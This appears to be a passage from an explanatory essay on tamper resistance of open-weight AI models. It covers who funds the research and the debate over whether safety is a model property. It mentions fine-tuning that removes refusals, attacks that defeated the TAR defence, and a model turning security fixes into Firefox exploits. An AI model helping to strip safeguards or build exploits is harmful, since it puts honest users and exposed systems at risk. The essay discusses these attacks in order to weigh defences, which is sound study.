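Governments, universities and non-profits do much of the published work on tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues' review of the field has 22 authors. Four list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, and most of the others are at universities or at non-profits such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. None lists a company that trains leading models. The UK institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford collaborated on the *Deep Ignorance* study, and FAR.AI built the toolkit for measuring the safety gap.

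Companies have contributed too. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in its most dangerous form, Anthropic published experiments on data filtering, and Thinking Machines offered computing credits to outside researchers. These are exceptions, because companies have little commercial incentive to do this work.

Academic researchers also face the limited rewards that Casper and colleagues describe. TAR's developers had to make a model resist many attacks without ruining it, while the researchers who retested TAR needed only to find an attack that worked. Both kinds of work are valuable, but a published defence can lose much of its apparent value within months.

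A public institute can fund work that has no commercial return, so it is well suited to supporting a collective good such as tamper resistance. It can also test several companies' models without a stake in which one looks best. But it can't require a developer to filter training data or delay a release unless a law gives it that power. Most institutes and universities also can't train models on the scale of the leading companies, so they develop defences on much smaller models and rely on companies to find out whether the results hold for larger ones.

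Getting a technique adopted can be harder than developing it. The UK AI Security Institute expects that the main barrier to tracing modified models will be persuading developers and distribution platforms to use the methods. A tracing system has little value if Hugging Face doesn't run it. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their methods and test results along with their weights, so that outside researchers can see which safeguards companies have tried and whether they worked.

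### The argument that safety is not a model property

All of these proposals assume that trying to make the model itself safe is worthwhile. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned this in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on circumstances the model can't see. For example, the same persuasive email to a company's customers could be marketing or part of a fraud. A model could avoid helping criminals by refusing to write such emails, but it would then be useless to honest businesses that need them.

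Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should sit outside the model, where more context is available. An email provider, for example, can check who sent a message, how many copies went out and where the links lead. On this view, developers should test models mainly to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. Tamper resistance would matter much less, because even a safeguard that nobody could remove would still lack the information needed to judge requests.

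This argument is persuasive for fraud, disinformation and much of cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests look alike. It is weaker when the information is dangerous in nearly anyone's hands. Very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, so the model needs little context to refuse. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments also suggest that one kind of safety can be partly a property of the model. A model that never learned the relevant biology is less useful to an attacker in any setting, although the attacker can still supply some of the missing information.

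The argument also doesn't remove the need to protect honest users. The company behind the study aid can add filters around its chatbot, but it will do so only if it knows that fine-tuning may have weakened the refusals. Someone also has to pay for outside defences, and the incentives to do so are weak for some of the same reasons as with safeguards in the model. Hospitals that put off replacing old computers, for example, don't bear all the losses when an attacker uses those computers to reach other organisations.

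MacCarthy rejects the blunter argument that safety controls on open models are pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models, and nobody takes this as a reason to leave those models unprotected. The comparison is imperfect, since the company behind a closed model can still monitor its use and shut it down. But MacCarthy is right about casual and accidental misuse, which refusals can prevent even if an expert could remove them in minutes.

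The two positions lead to different uses of the same money. After Lee showed that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes into working Firefox exploits, a developer might have spent money trying to make the next model's refusals harder to remove. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, that money would be better spent getting the fixes to users sooner, which would also protect users from attackers who use a different model or no model.
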